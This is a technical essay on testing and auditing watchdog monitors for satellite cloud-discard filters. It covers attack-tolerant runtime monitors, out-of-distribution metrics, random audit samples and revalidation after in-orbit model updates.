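*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when a monitor can still work if some of its measurements are false. In the paper, a learned controller balances the load between cells in a mobile-phone network. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches to a verified controller when the system nears an unsafe state. The attacker can influence the learned controller and send any values through a fixed set of at most q measurement channels.

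The main theorem concerns a monitor that intervenes only once the system has left a set of normal states. If up to q channels may be false, such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the system's state can still be worked out after removing any 2q channels. In the simplest case, several sensors measure the same quantity. If one of them may be false (q = 1), three sensors meet the condition because removing any two still leaves one, and the monitor can rely on the two that agree. Two sensors aren't enough, because the monitor can't tell which one is false.

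Al-Eryani also proves a less demanding version, in which the monitor has to work out only the part of the state that affects safety. Channels that the attacker can't influence help even more. In a six-cell example with three trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate all six untrusted channels being false, instead of only two.

A more cautious monitor can switch whenever any state consistent with the measurements would be unsafe. This preserves safety even when the main condition fails, but the attacker can then force the switch at will.

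These proofs assume noise-free measurements and a known linear model of how the load changes. With noise, the main condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. A discard filter doesn't fit this setting, because successive images don't follow a simple equation and the watchdog checks each one separately. The proofs therefore provide no equivalent guarantee for a satellite.

The argument for trusted channels is still useful because the satellite's clock and orbit, or a second instrument, can provide evidence outside the control of someone who alters the image. Position and time can show that a discard falls outside the tested regions, but not that an image from a familiar region is genuine. A second instrument could sometimes show that, provided the same change in the scene didn't mislead it too.

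Holding every suspicious image also gives an attacker a way to fill the storage. Limiting the space each kind of flag can use would contain the damage, but once a limit is reached, the mission system has to choose which suspicious images to discard.

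## Testing on the ground and auditing in orbit

A watchdog that runs reliably on the flight computer may still miss most of the wrongful discards. A team can measure how many it misses on the ground, where they know which images should have been kept, but in orbit the satellite deletes the discarded images, so the team can't check them.

### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

Researchers usually rate OOD detectors by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores above a randomly chosen familiar one. FPR95 is the share of familiar images the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

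Some papers reverse the second definition. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and reports the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. An FPR95 of 25% can therefore mean that 25% of familiar images raise false alarms or that 25% of unfamiliar images are missed, depending on the paper.

A watchdog with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the familiar and unfamiliar scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the watchdog must also flag 25% of the familiar ones. In the earlier example of 6,000 discards, 300 of them unfamiliar, it would flag 285 unfamiliar images and about 1,400 familiar ones. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too good when unfamiliar inputs are rare, and recommends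 a measure that takes precision into account. *OOD-RL-Bench* also found detectors with a useful AUROC for some kinds of anomaly but a high false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

The more basic problem is that both measures count a flag on an unfamiliar image as a success even when the discard was correct. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that the ideal OOD score depends only on how common an image is in unfamiliar and familiar data, not on the primary model's answers.

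One paper ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each detected out-of-distribution (OOD) images and by how well it identified regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. On everyday photographs with about 50 human labels each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. On faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. A discard watchdog needs to predict all wrongful discards, including those on images too ambiguous for any model to classify reliably. Its task is therefore closer to predicting total risk, the whole of the expected error. On the photographs, the rankings by total risk and by regret were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.96.

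Guérin and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they compared six monitors in 54 laboratory scenarios. A monitor that draws a simple box around familiar activations caught the largest share of the classifier's errors, but it had no comparable lead in catching OOD images.

The usual measures for filters that look for objects can omit the worst cases. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes that AUROC and FPR95 don't account for unknown objects that a detector ignores, so a test of such a filter has to count discard decisions instead of bounding boxes.

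### Wrongful discards recovered

A more useful measure fixes the number of images the mission can hold, H, and asks how many of the good ones are among them:

recovery = wrongful discards among the H held images / all wrongful discards

The 6,000 discards included 147 wrongful ones. The earlier example compared two watchdogs that each flagged 525 images with the same detection rates, but one tended to miss the images that looked most like cloud:

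| Which 525 discards the mission holds | Wrongful discards recovered | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 13 | 9% |
| Flags that tend to miss images most like cloud | 48 | 33% |
| Flags spread evenly over good and bad discards | 75 | 51% |
| Perfect choice | 147 | 100% |

An OOD test at this threshold would rate the middle two as equal.

A watchdog must at least beat holding discards at random. A harder baseline uses the primary model's own confidence and holds the 525 discards with the lowest probability of "cloudy". This needs no extra module and should do well on half-cloudy images near the cut-off, but it would do badly on confident mistakes like the Aral Sea image. Plain confidence did as well as some more elaborate scores on satellite images, so the team can't assume the watchdog will beat it.

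Both methods should run on the same images, because the comparison depends on the images where their results differ. For example, the watchdog might recover 20 images that confidence misses, while confidence recovers 8 that the watchdog misses. Equally good methods would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Counts of 12 and 8 would be very weak evidence that either method is better.

### A ground test with whole groups withheld

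A random split of the images makes the test too easy, because neighbouring tiles from one pass end up on both sides. The team should instead withhold whole groups:

1. Choose regions, seasons, sensors and event types, such as wildfires or floods, and keep every image of each one out of the primary model's training and the watchdog's fitting and calibration.
2. Fix both modules and the threshold.
3. Replay the images in the order a satellite would record them, with the real buffer, ground contacts and reply times.
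4. Count a wrongful discard as recovered only if the image is still available when the ground team or a later check decides to keep it.
5. Repeat the replay with random holding and with the model's own confidence, using the same storage.

If the flight model was trained on images of Greenland, withholding them requires training a second copy, which will make different mistakes. Such copies are useful for choosing a watchdog design, but the final test needs the flight model itself and images that were not used to build it.

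The replay matters because a good average can hide a week of poor results. If the watchdog flags 200 wrongful discards but the buffer overwrites 80 of those images before anyone replies, the mission recovers 120. Orbit-AWARE's replay limited transmission but used an artificial image order, whereas a test of a cloud filter should keep the natural order.

Results for each group also need to stay separate. Here is an invented pair:

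| Withheld group | Wrongful discards | Recovered | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Winter snow | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Both together | 240 | 184 | 77% |

The 77% figure would hold for a satellite that encountered these two problems in exactly this proportion. For snow, almost any other arrangement would serve a mission better.

Parts of this procedure already exist. *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks for Persistence, a small satellite from the Canadian company Mission Control. The satellite's primary model sorts image tiles into 11 classes of land cover, snow and cloud, but does not discard any. Before launch, each model had to reach 70% accuracy, run on hardware like the satellite's, and be tested on a small set of images from another satellite with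 the same type of camera. The team also split its data into four seasonal blocks, trained on the first, tested on the second, and so on.

Accuracy on the next season fell at the second step and then rose. Bonham-Carter and colleagues suggest that it rose because the model had by then seen three-quarters of the training data, which means the test mixed the effect of a new season with the effect of more data. Training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, once for each season, would separate the two effects. The 70% requirement is also a weak check on deletion, since a model can meet it and still discard most of the snow.

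### Keeping some discards at random

Once the satellite is in orbit, people can label the images it holds but not those it deletes, so the labels come from a biased sample. If people check all 525 flagged images and find 75 good ones, they learn that 14% of flags were justified. They learn nothing about the 5,475 unflagged discards, which in the example include another 72 good images.

The remedy is an audit sample, a set of discards that the satellite keeps at random, whatever the primary model and watchdog say, so that people can check them. If the true share of wrongful discards among the unflagged images is p, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

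p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Unflagged discards checked | Upper limit if none is wrongful |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the example, the true mistake rate is 72/5,475, or 1.3%. An audit of 60 would find no mistakes about 45% of the time, which could easily wrongly reassure a team that wanted a 1% limit. An audit of 300 would find none only about 2% of the time.

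An audit that finds wrongful discards can still be used to estimate the watchdog's recovery. Finding four in a sample of 300 gives an estimate of about 73 among all the unflagged images, and so a recovery of about 75/(75 + 73), or 51%. Because four is a small count, the 95% range for recovery is wide, from 29% to 79%. A single audit of this size is much better for checking a limit than for comparing two watchdogs.

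Rare scenes need their own samples. If snow makes up 5% of unflagged discards, a random sample of 300 would include about 15 snow images, and finding no mistakes in those 15 would only show that the error rate for snow is below 18%. The mission could instead check 60 snow discards and 240 others, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all unflagged discards. Six mistakes in the 60 and one in the 240 would give an overall error rate of 0.05 × 6/60 + 0.95 × 1/240, or 0.9%. The more important result would be that about 10% of the snow discards were wrong.

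Audit images share the buffer with flagged images. Collecting 300 over four weeks means about 11 a day, and holding each for five days takes 11 × 5 × 50 megabytes, or 2.75 gigabytes. The flagged images in the earlier example already filled 18.75 of the buffer's 20 gigabytes, so the mission would have to keep flagged images for four days instead of five. It should also protect the audit images from being overwritten, because otherwise the sample would lose images on the days when flags were most common.

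Downlink capacity is less of an obstacle if thumbnails are enough. At 0.2 megabytes each, 300 take up 60 megabytes, less than a day's S-band capacity in the earlier example. Joukhadar and colleagues had much less capacity. The SpIRIT satellite could send about one megabyte a day, shared with other instruments, and one of its thumbnails took up half of that, so 300 would have needed at least 150 days. Weather records supplied labels for 101 of the mission's 128 images, and people labelled the other 27. If weather records could label the same share of an audit's images, only about 63 of the 300 thumbnails would be needed. The weather labels would also need spot checks, because the audit would miss any of the model's mistakes that the labels share.

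### Seasons, sensors and new model versions

An audit describes the period in which the satellite collected the audited data. A watchdog calibrated between May and August has no confirmed discards from January, and 300 clean results from summer provide little evidence about snow. Sensors also change as they age. The stored test images that check for damaged software won't reveal this, because they don't pass through the camera.

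The team can refit the watchdog with new confirmed discards. Adding every unflagged discard automatically would take much less work but give much worse results, because each snowfield the watchdog missed would become an example of a normal discard and make the watchdog even less likely to flag the next one.

A comparison of activations can give an early warning without labels. Vallez, Rodriguez-Bobada and colleagues, in *Measuring AI model performance and domain shift in unlabelled image data*, compared the distribution P of each of 512 activations on new images with its distribution Q on training images. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

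JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all values. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. The method is intended for satellites, but the researchers tested it on photographs of retinas that they blurred, brightened or sharpened. Accuracy usually fell as the divergence rose. Averaged over five trained models, the correlation between the two was −0.91 for blurring, −0.81 for brightening and −0.87 for sharpening, but for one model the correlation under brightening was only −0.33.

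Vallez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect a change in what the classes mean. If snowfields start to produce the activations that cloud used to, the divergence can stay at zero while the model discards the wrong images. A rise in the divergence is a good reason for an extra audit, but planned audits should still go ahead when it stays steady.

Updating the primary model can break the watchdog even if every discard decision stays the same. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, the two activations had variances of 4 and 1, so an image at (4, 1) had a D² of 5, within the limit of 5.99. Suppose the new version has the same two activations in the opposite order, with the later weights swapped to match. The model's output is identical, but the watchdog now receives (1, 4), calculates a D² of 1/4 + 16/1 = 16.25, and raises a flag. Real retraining changes the activations less neatly,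 and it can just as easily make the watchdog miss an image it should flag.

### Choosing images for retraining

Audit samples are useful for measuring errors, but they aren't necessarily the best images for retraining a model. In *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to study how to choose images for retraining. Their primary model estimated the position and orientation of a model spacecraft and had trained on 300 images with a plain space background. It then received 100 batches of 20 images, some with Earth in the background or lens flare, and with a growing number of faulty pixels. After each batch, the researchers labelled some of the images and retrained the model.

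Labelling randomly selected images improved the model, and labelling the images it was most uncertain about generally improved it more. The best method also selected for variety, so that the labels didn't all go to images of lens flare. It performed about as well as labelling every image, with half as many labels. However, the simulation never deleted an image, and the labels arrived before the next batch, which can't be relied on in orbit.

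A mission therefore needs to select two sets of discarded images, one for retraining and a random sample for estimating the error rate. Varied, uncertain images are good for retraining, but their error rate would greatly overstate the rate among ordinary discards. The random sample gives an unbiased estimate. Even a perfect error score would not be enough to choose the retraining set, since Paplhám and colleagues found that selecting images by their true regret often produced worse training sets than selecting at random.

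### SpIRIT's update in orbit

SpIRIT retrained its cloud detector on board, using its own images. Joukhadar and colleagues report that the original detector, trained on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles, had an AUROC of only 0.555 on the mission's 128 images. The ground team picked the ten images where the detector's output and the weather records differed most, and sent up only the labels. The satellite then adjusted only the network's last layer.

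The team compared the two versions on 20 other images, 17 cloudy and 3 clear:

| Result on the same 20 images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2 | 19 |
| F1 for "cloudy" | 0.100 | 0.971 |
| AUROC | 0.284 | 0.794 |
| Images called cloudy | 3 | 18 |
| Clear images called cloudy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

This is an impressive demonstration that a small satellite can update its own model, but it is very weak evidence for letting the new version delete images. A program that called every image cloudy would have an F1 of 0.92 on this set. The errors that would cause wrongful deletions fell from two to one, and one such error in 18 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%. Sixteen of the 20 labels came from weather records rather than people.

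The updated detector called many more images cloudy, which is also odd because all ten training images were labelled clear. A larger audit might have explained this, and the team had planned to run the new version on 118 images, but the spacecraft developed faults and only the first 20 results came back.

SpIRIT did not use the detector to delete images, and it had no watchdog. A watchdog that read the detector's second-to-last layer would have given each image the same score before and after the update. But after the update, the detector would have sent it 18 of the 20 images as discards instead of 3, so a threshold calibrated on the old discards would no longer have had a known false-alarm rate.

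### Two-stage commit

A satellite can test an update before giving it control. Kaczmarek's *Self-Organizing Resilience for Long-Term Threat Adaptation in Neuromorphic Space Systems* proposes a two-stage commit with rollback for a network that monitors telemetry on a simulated space station near the Moon. The network can add neurons when it fails to represent a new kind of attack. Each change first runs in a "shadow" copy with no control over the station. It takes effect only if it stays within limits on false alarms, delay and energy and improves F1 by at least 0.05. Otherwise, the software restores the saved version. The software logs the result in both cases.

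In the simulation, the software rolled back 23% of attempted changes. The adapted network's F1 score on the new attack was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for a fixed network. Kaczmarek tested only one attack over a short period and did not prove that repeated changes would remain stable.

The same two stages would suit a discard filter, but rolling back the software would not recover images that the new version had already deleted. The shadow stage therefore has to supply nearly all the evidence, and the satellite should keep a larger audit sample for a while after the change.

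During the shadow stage, the old version still controls deletion. Images that it keeps but the new version would discard can reach the ground as usual, so people can check them. Images that both versions would discard reach the ground only in the audit sample. The team needs both groups, weighted by their real shares, because the audit sample contains no images that the old version kept.

### Revalidating the model and the watchdog together

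The rate that matters is the share of wrongful discards among images that the primary model discards and the watchdog doesn't flag. Changing either module changes which images those are, so the evidence belongs to a particular model, watchdog and threshold in combination. What the team has to redo depends on the change:

| Change | Effect on the watchdog | Work needed before a new audit |
|---|---|---|
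| New cut-off for "cloudy" | Same scores, different discards | Recalibrate the threshold |
| New last layer | Same scores if it reads an earlier layer, different discards | Recalibrate the threshold |
| Fully retrained model | Different activations and discards | Refit the score, then recalibrate |
| New watchdog | Different scores, same discards | Recalibrate the threshold |
| New season, region or ageing sensor | Different images | Add confirmed discards, refit if needed, then recalibrate |

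Every row ends with an audit, so a new combination may delete images only after people have checked at least 3/α randomly chosen unflagged discards and found none wrongful, where α is the mission's limit. That means 300 checks for a 1% limit and 60 for 5%, in each kind of scene where the mission wants to allow deletion. The combination must also recover more wrongful discards in the ground replay than the model's own confidence does, and its flags must fit in the buffer. Until then, the old combination stays in control if its evidence is still current. Otherwise, the satellite should hold the affected discards.

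A good update will sometimes fail this rule. A version with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing 300 checks without a mistake. A mission can allow for this by planning a larger audit that permits some mistakes, such as one mistake in 473 checks for the same 1% limit. It has to choose the larger audit in advance, because checking more images only after a failure gives a bad version extra chances to pass. Testing many versions also raises the chance that a bad one passes. If ten versions each have a true rate right at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

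If a rollback restores the old model but leaves the new watchdog in place, the satellite will run a combination that nobody has tested. The satellite should therefore store and restore the two modules, their threshold and their calibration data as one package.
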